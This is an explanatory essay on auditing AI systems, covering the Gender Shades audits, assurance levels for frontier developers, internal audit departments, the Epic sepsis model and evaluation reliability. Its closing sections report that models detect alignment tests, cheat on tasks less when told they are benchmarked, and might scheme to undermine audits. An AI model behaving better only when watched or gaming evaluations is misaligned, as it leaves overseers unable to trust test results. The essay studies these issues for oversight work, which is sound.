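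The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool predicts good work. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large enough sample and be useless to the employer. A ratio of 0.70 might mean that the tool penalises something irrelevant, such as a gap in employment, or that fewer applicants in one group had a licence the job requires. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to find out what the tool measures and compare its scores with how people later performed.

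How employers use the scores also matters, because one recruiter might reject everybody below a cut-off while another reads every application and treats the score as a hint. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight may therefore not need an audit. The required comparisons also leave out age and disability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as an example of a scope that appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

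A low ratio gives an auditor good reason to investigate a tool, but it does not explain why the selection rates differ. A high ratio shows only that the tool selected the listed groups at similar rates.

### Outside audits of deployed products

Researchers can also test a product that the public is already using, often without the company's help. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, describe several ways to collect the data, including these:

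- *Scraping*: A program copies what a website displays. It can gather a lot of material but usually shows little about how the site responds to different users.
- *Sock puppets*: Testers create fake accounts with chosen characteristics and compare what each one sees. This is close to an experiment, but fake users don't behave quite like real ones.
- *Crowdsourcing*: Real users record what they see, often with a browser extension. The data is realistic, but the users differ in many ways at once, which makes causes hard to identify.
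- *Official data feeds*: Some companies let researchers request data directly. Researchers then have to trust that it matches what users see, or find a way to check.

Suppose a tester suspects that a job site hides senior posts from older people. The tester creates 100 accounts that are identical except that half give a birth date in 1965 and half in 1995. If the accounts with the 1965 date consistently see fewer senior posts, the tester can conclude that the stated age affected the results on that site at that time. The test would not show whether anyone intended this, or which part of the software was responsible.

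Many sites forbid scraping and fake accounts in their terms of service, and some block testers they detect. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that outsiders can sometimes still carry out meaningful audits with restricted access. With a company's support, outsiders can produce more precise and widely applicable findings and learn more about causes.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known evidence that a narrow public test can change products. It was an outside audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and it covered products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru used the products much as a customer would, without seeing the models or the training data.

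About 80 and 86 per cent of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, so the researchers built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

Across all the portraits, the products were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but got 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong. For Face++ and IBM, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 35 per cent. Poor photographs from some countries could have explained the gap. The researchers therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both skin groups, and found much the same pattern.

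The mix of people in a test set can hide a high error rate for one group. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the new set, on which Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3 per cent. They made up only 4.4 per cent of one of the older sets. If the product's error rate for each group had been the same on that set as on the new one, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2 per cent.

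The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without naming any of them in the paper, then published the names in February 2018. Naming several competitors at once gave each a reason to worry that the others would improve first. IBM released a new version about two months after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

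| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6 |

The three named companies might have improved their products even without the audit, and without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can compare the rates of improvement. But the audit probably at least sped up the changes, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted. The companies didn't have the researchers' set of portraits, although they could have assembled a similar one from the published description.

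The follow-up also shows the value of independent measurement. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 per cent in the table. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence.

### Which audits lead to accountability

Supporters of the lifecycle view can point out how much the test missed. To address the weakness, IBM later built a large collection of face photographs, taking them from the website Flickr without the photograph owners' consent. Rerunning the test could show whether the error rate had fallen, but not where the photographs came from. A low error rate also doesn't settle whether a company should guess people's sex from their faces at all.

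A system that improves on one task may not improve on another. In 2019, NIST studied 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

Most audits have had less visible effects than Gender Shades. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. Only some led to accountability, such as a redesigned product, a fine or a ban. Academic audits mostly measured bias or other failures and rarely demanded specific changes. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 per cent of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, compared with a third of the abstracts of studies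 that examined the wider setting, for instance through workshops with child welfare workers and affected families.

The survey found that audits by journalists had the greatest impact. One investigation helped end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Others contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the choice of target, the scope and the way auditors communicate their results usually matter more than the technical details of the evaluation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from this that auditors should state their reasons and goals for assessing a system as well as their methods.

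The survey probably overstates the gap between journalists and academics, because it compares hundreds of papers with the work of two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup. It also supports the lifecycle side less than its criticism of academic testing might suggest, because the journalists were outsiders who usually examined products after release and relied heavily on measurements. Unlike most academics, they combined those measurements with interviews, documents and a public campaign for attention.

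The survey found that audits were more likely to get a response when auditors named a specific target and asked for a specific action, though too narrow a scope could hide the wider causes of a problem. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. HireVue did announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group had complained to a federal regulator. Birhane and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to appear accountable without changing much.

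### Why process reviews need tests

Supporters of narrow tests can accept most of these criticisms and still object to a review without tests. Such a review can show that a company has a fairness policy, that a manager approved each release and that the files are complete, but not that the product treats people fairly. Birhane and colleagues themselves say regulators' audits tend to be "procedural rather than substantive".

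Gender Shades illustrates the problem. None of the three companies' documentation reported the software's accuracy on existing tests for this task. A reviewer could have asked for the missing figures, but someone still had to run the software on photographs of enough darker-skinned women to discover that it misclassified up to a third of them. Even a company with complete documentation might have tested its product on the older photographs and recorded an excellent score in good faith.

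This objection is weak against SMACTR, whose auditors run their own tests, and stronger against a certificate based on samples of paperwork. An auditor who wants to know how a system behaves and why needs both methods, since each can find faults the other would miss.

| Possible fault | Narrow test | Lifecycle audit |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes more errors for one group | Can measure the gap, given enough people from that group | Can find it only by running a test or checking someone else's |
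| A company exaggerates its product's accuracy | Can expose this by repeating the measurement | Can trace how the company produced its figure |
| Users can provoke harmful outputs | Can prove that a failure exists, but not that none remain | Can show whether anyone looked for such failures and fixed them |
| The company's test data leaves out some users | Can reveal the effect if outsiders bring new data | Can find the gap in the data records |
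| Developers collected training data without consent | Can seldom detect this | Can find it in records and interviews |
| The tool measures something irrelevant to the job | Can detect this only by comparing scores with later performance | Can question the choice of target before anyone builds the tool |
| Staff rely too heavily on the output | Can detect this only if the test includes the staff | Can find signs of it in logs, interviews and trials |
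| Performance declines after release | Can measure the decline if someone repeats the test | Can show whether anyone is monitoring and who has to respond |
| Nobody has the authority to withdraw the system | Cannot detect this | Can find it by asking who makes the decision |

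## Auditing the developer as well as the system

The largest AI developers run many models at once but sell access to only some of them. A company may use its most capable model internally before releasing it, give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards, and store every version on computers that a thief could break into. Even an excellent test of the public product would not cover these practices.

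Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine the company as a whole. Their proposal concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and mainly models whose parameters the developer keeps secret. Some of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain work if audits became common. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits, but that carrying out audits is not its main aim.

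### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a company that rests on a correct finding about one of its parts. They describe four ways this can happen:

- *Portfolio blindness*: Auditors examine the most visible system, often the flagship product, and miss a riskier one elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
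- *Configuration drift*: Engineers change the software around the model after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. The model stays the same, but the system behaves differently.
- *Unsafe combinations*: Parts that are safe alone can be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when other software leads it through a long task in small steps.
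- *Boundary mismatch*: The company protects its public product well and its stored models badly. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the company's filters.

The danger of theft is real, since thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

To avoid these errors, the paper recommends that a lead auditor combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so records of how the company used its chips can reveal a model it did not disclose. Evidence about governance helps auditors judge the rest. Knowing who wrote a safety report and what that person stood to gain from a favourable one helps them decide how far to trust it.

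### What auditors would check

The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- *intentional misuse*, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons;
- *unintended system behaviour*, such as deleting important files or pursuing goals that nobody intended;
- *information security*, including theft of models or customers' data, and sabotage;
- *emergent social phenomena*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

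In each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A company might claim, for example, that its filters block instructions for making nerve agents, that no employee acting alone can copy a model, or that a safety committee approved the latest release. Testers could check the first claim from outside the company, but not the other two.

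The authors compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did significant harm. This is somewhat reassuring, but past incidents are a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. The authors deliberately leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. They also find that California's and New York's frontier AI laws omit the social category and that companies' policies cover it only partly, so auditors would have few standards to apply to it.

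### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors who spend three weeks testing a model can't be as confident as those who spend three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, and those at the two higher levels should also find deliberate deception.

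| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Auditors found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in the time they had |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
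| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections of buildings | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

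Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model capable of serious cyberattacks without effective safeguards. At AAL-1, auditors could turn off the filters to see whether the model can write working attack code, then turn them back on and try to bypass them. But they would have to rely on the company's word that customers use the version they tested.

At AAL-2, auditors could check this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two versions. They would also repeat some of the developer's tests and read the records of the release decision. But they could still miss a dangerous model that staff used only internally, if it fell outside the audit sample.

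At AAL-3, the auditors would follow training and releases as they happened and compare them with the use of the company's chips. To deceive them, the company would have to tamper with the monitoring. Auditors at AAL-4 would look for such tampering, for instance by taking sample chips apart, and would offer rewards to whistleblowers. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

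In January 2026, the authors considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. They projected AAL-3 for early 2027 and AAL-4 for late 2027, though both dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

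AAL-1 is close to what AI companies already do. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens it to the outside evaluations they currently use. The people who proposed AAL-1 say its first audits include a review by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They concede that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

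The case for auditing the whole company is strong, but auditors could not fully act on it when it was made. An AAL-1 audit provides little information about the company beyond the one system it covers. Auditors begin to look at wider practices only at AAL-2.

### An audit department inside the company

Companies can start by auditing themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department, like those in banks and listed companies, that examines the rest of the organisation and reports to its board. A chief audit executive runs it separately from the teams that build and test models. SMACTR's auditors report to the leaders who decide whether to launch a system, whereas these auditors can tell the board if those leaders decide badly.

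Gomez and colleagues divide the department's audits into three levels and compare them on durability, cost and friction (how much an audit disrupts the company's development and release of models).

| Audit level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and how reliably filters block harmful outputs | Fast | High | High |
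| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of stored models, response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, ways to raise concerns | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | The whole chain from the model to the board | Slowly | High | Medium |

Findings about a model soon go out of date because attackers keep finding new ways around its filters and developers keep changing the model. Audits of the model are also expensive because they need scarce specialists and secure equipment, and a release may have to wait for the results. But of the three kinds of audit, only these measure how dangerous the model is.

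System-level auditors can use established methods from computer security. They can find out whether staff would notice and stop an attack, but not how often attacks on the model succeed. Governance-level auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents. Lines of authority change less often than software.

The findings that are easiest to obtain and stay valid longest are therefore the least direct evidence of danger. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers used them. A governance audit that checked only the documents could have given the company a good report.

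The ratings in the table are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The rating for all three levels combined looks optimistic. The authors reason that controls at one level can make up for weaknesses at another, but a recent audit of the developer's board does not make up for an outdated test of a model's abilities.

On staffing, they favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The specialists add skills and credibility, while the most sensitive material can stay with employees. Brundage and colleagues think a company's own audit department is not independent enough to reassure outsiders, so they would have it supplement a third-party audit, not replace it.

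### Planning the audits

The department has too few people to examine everything, so it concentrates on the largest residual risks. Gomez and colleagues describe five stages, with invented examples:

1. *Understand the organisation.* Auditors read its strategy, board papers and published safety commitments.
2. *Identify and assess risks.* They record each risk in a register with a score for likelihood and impact. In the example, a catastrophic cyberattack by an outside user scores 15 and is rising. A test that fails to detect a dangerous ability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by insiders scores 8.
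3. *List what they could audit.* They trace how the cyberattack might happen and mark each point where the company could prevent or contain it. These points include the tests of the model's abilities, the filters, the monitoring of users, the response to incidents and the release decision.
4. *Write the audit plan.* The sample plan gives 100 days to tests of cyber abilities in the first quarter, 100 days to filters in the second and 80 days to incident response in the third. The board or one of its committees approves the plan.
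5. *Carry out the audits and report.* For each control, auditors check whether the design is sound and whether it works in practice.

The sample finding, on incident logs, is that the company had deleted parts of users' conversations under its normal rules before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, and the report gives the manager's response and names who is responsible for the fix.

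This method depends heavily on the scores in the register. Insiders' misuse of unreleased models had the lowest score, and the sample plan includes no audit aimed specifically at it. Yet this is one of the risks outsiders are least able to check, and the one that most clearly justifies having auditors inside the company.

### Evidence and control tests

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information shows who is responsible for what, and procedural information describes how a control should work. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical information includes logs, test results and the model's parameters. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works.

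Auditors do not always need the most sensitive material. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain an open model to be dangerous, and recommended changes. It did this without access to the model's parameters, so it could comment on the method but not confirm the results.

A table in the paper matches evidence to control tests, which are checks on whether a particular safeguard works. It covers five phases of development and use, but not retirement. These are some of its entries:

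| Phase | Evidence | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, the company's rules on when a model is too dangerous to develop or release | Find a documented case in which the framework halted or materially changed a decision |
| Governance and strategy | Full minutes of the board and risk committee | Look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern |
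| Data governance | Logs of what filters removed from the training data | Confirm that the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
| Model development | Saved copies of the model's parameters | Check that the released version is the one that went through safety tests |
| Evaluation before release | Complete reports of adversarial testing | Check that repairs address the cause of a failure and not just the wording that revealed it |
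| Monitoring after release | Incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes in the model, controls or policies |

Gomez and colleagues describe each test in a single line. An auditor testing the safety framework might start with a list of every model the company considered releasing in the past year, not just those it launched, so as to include any held back under the framework. The auditor would then compare each model's test results with the framework's limits and read the record of the release decision.

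Suppose the fictional developer considered six releases. Four models scored well below the limit for cyber abilities and came out on schedule. The fifth exceeded it, and the company delayed the release by five weeks to add monitoring. The sixth also exceeded it but came out on time, because a manager had approved an exception.

The five-week delay looks like the case the auditor wants, but a company could relabel an ordinary engineering delay as a safety decision. The auditor would therefore check whether the test result came before the decision to delay, and ask the engineers whether the model was otherwise ready. The auditor would investigate the exception separately, and report it to the board if the framework does not allow exceptions or the manager had no authority to approve one.

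If auditors find no case in which the framework changed a decision, the framework may be ineffective, or no model may have come near a limit. If the company raised a limit shortly before a release, that would suggest staff were working around the rules. Even a genuine case shows only that the framework changed one decision, so auditors have good reason to search the minutes for unresolved concerns as well.

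### The Code of Practice commitment

European rules give developers a reason to keep such records. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission calls the Code an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying duties would begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

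Under Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice*, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in an unofficial online copy, signatories allocate responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The four responsibilities are oversight, management, support and monitoring, and assurance. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. Whoever provides assurance tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company handles systemic risk adequately.

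One accepted way to meet the assurance part is to appoint someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and, "as appropriate", by outside assurance. In small and medium-sized companies, the board can assess the process itself from time to time. The department that Gomez and colleagues describe would fit this commitment well, and they wrote their paper partly to help companies meet it.

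Fortune reports that some people read parts of the AI Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors. But Commitment 8 of the Code assigns responsibilities to outside auditors only "if available". If no independent evaluator took part in testing the model, however, the Code requires the developer to justify this in its report to the Commission's AI Office. A signatory is therefore under more pressure to let outsiders test its model than to let them audit its organisation.

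The Code also requires signatories to keep records of their key risk management decisions and give them to the AI Office on request. The office could use these records to look for cases where the safety framework changed a release. The law firm Latham & Watkins objects in its briefing *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code's detailed guidelines on audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and division of responsibilities.

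### Experts, secrets and methods

There may not be enough people to audit developers as well as systems. As Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also argues that auditors need to talk to staff, because even a million documents would be useless to them on their own.

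Brundage and colleagues reply that no single firm needs all the skills. A lead auditor could hire specialists in areas such as biological weapons or computer security and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also want an accreditation programme and extra training for academics, many of whom have the technical skills. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary technology auditors can do much of the system-level work. These replies are more convincing for audits of systems and governance than for tests of the models themselves, where specialists are scarcest.

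Confidentiality is a harder problem because the information auditors most need is often what a thief or rival would most want. Both papers suggest using secure rooms from which nobody can remove data and dividing sensitive material among several auditors. Companies can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can see. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examine the hidden reasoning of two models.

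Technology may eventually let outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that does this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Cryptographers can also prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, though Brundage and colleagues say this needs more research before it is efficient enough for large-scale use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions. Gomez and colleagues think auditors should lower the level of assurance and explain what they could not examine.

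Methods of testing also lag behind the models. According to Krywko, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they seem to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

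Brundage and colleagues want the goals of an audit to stay fixed while the methods change. They want auditors to be free to choose their own tests, and they call for early trials of the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need. In January 2026, they thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and those months have now passed. Minutes and decision records are not vulnerable to this kind of scheming, so company-level evidence becomes more valuable as models become harder to test. But auditors still need reliable tests to judge whether the decisions in those records were right.

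The paper acknowledges that better auditing methods would not provide standards to audit against. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and barely specify how strict it must be. Even an AAL-4 audit could therefore, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, establish only that the company had followed limits it set itself.

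## Does a test passed before release predict safety in use?

Supporters of narrow tests expect a system to perform about as well in use as it did in a well-made test, and they expect the worst failures to come from products whose makers tested them badly or not at all. Supporters of the lifecycle view expect large gaps between test results and performance in use, even after good tests, because many causes of harm lie outside the model.

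Predictions from pre-release tests are easiest to check in medicine, where hospitals record what happens to each patient. Such records rarely exist for general-purpose models. The most capable models also complicate testing because they can often detect when they are being tested.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients.

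*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

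The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

AUC is easy to misread. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US government institute that funded the research, describes the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". That figure is the model's AUC. At the threshold the researchers used, the model detected 33 per cent of cases.

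Supporters of the lifecycle view predict this kind of gap between claimed and measured performance. But the Michigan study was itself a narrow test, and it found the problem without reviewing how Epic had built the model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports its performance in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own earlier tests at three sites. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

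This time the developer's test was a good guide to accuracy in use, as supporters of narrow tests would expect once the developer had fixed the earlier flaws. But Epic gave the researchers its figures in February 2025, after three of the four health systems had finished collecting data, so the figures were not a forecast published in advance. Each health system had also adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, so the result may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

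Accuracy is also only part of safety. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to find out whether the model reduced deaths.

### Recalls of medical devices

Researchers can't tell from a single product how well tests predict safety in general, so they have looked for patterns in recalls, in which a maker corrects a product or takes it off the market. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a new trial on patients.

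*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Makers had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

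Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. This supports the view that testing matters, but it doesn't show how much the type of test matters. Among recalled devices, those validated on old records averaged 1.9 recalls each, those validated in prospective trials averaged 2.0, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4.

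A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the sample, including 7.8 per cent of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. The gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for other features, such as whether the device included hardware. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

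The adjusted figures may understate the value of testing because Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after release. If a clinical study prevents such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the benefit the researchers were trying to measure.

The two studies also draw on much the same list of devices, so they are not independent evidence. *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) used the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled to train a model to predict recalls, and found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential factor. Because of the shared dataset, this finding is not independent evidence either, although the paper presents it as agreement between two independent methods.

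Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. A device that harms patients without anyone noticing never gets recalled, and a closely monitored device may be recalled for a minor fault. Companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, which would be consistent with the lifecycle view. The recall data gives buyers a reason to be wary of untested devices, but it does not show how well a good test result predicts safety.

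### Consistency in general-purpose models

Benchmark scores for general-purpose models usually show how often a model is right on a single try, but someone who wants to automate a task needs to know how likely the model is to be right every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured both. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

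The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. For every group, they produced a right answer at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

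Small error rates add up when a model repeats a task. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 61 per cent chance of getting 16 in a row right. In practice, errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so some users would see hardly any and others would see the same one repeatedly.

Kelly and colleagues used a better narrow test, not an audit, to show that a high score on one try can hide an unreliable system. Their exam does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because they kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly and chose ones where a failure would seem absurd. They also left out agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

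### Models that recognise tests

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it cheats or deceives people when it has the chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a problem with such tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026): a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

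Predicting safety in use from a test requires assuming that the system behaves the same way in both. That assumption was safe for the 300-patient test of the hospital alert, because software that reads a pulse cannot respond to being tested. But a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual during the test.

Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of tasks that it classifies as likely tests and 10 per cent of all others. If it classifies 96 per cent of test tasks as likely tests, but only 10 per cent of tasks in ordinary use, it will cheat on about 1.4 per cent of tasks during testing and about 9 per cent in use. Running thousands more tests would make the 1.4 per cent estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate in use.

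The AISI figure alone does not show that this is happening. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, and may also consider it in ordinary use. To decide how far to discount a good result, evaluators need to know whether models can tell tests from real use, and whether they behave differently when they do.

There is good evidence that AI models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure how often models consider this question unprompted.

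The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found little difference. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily 25 models complied with requests in different contexts and found a gap of more than 1 per cent in only five. Knecht and colleagues found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress statements about being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave.

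Newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

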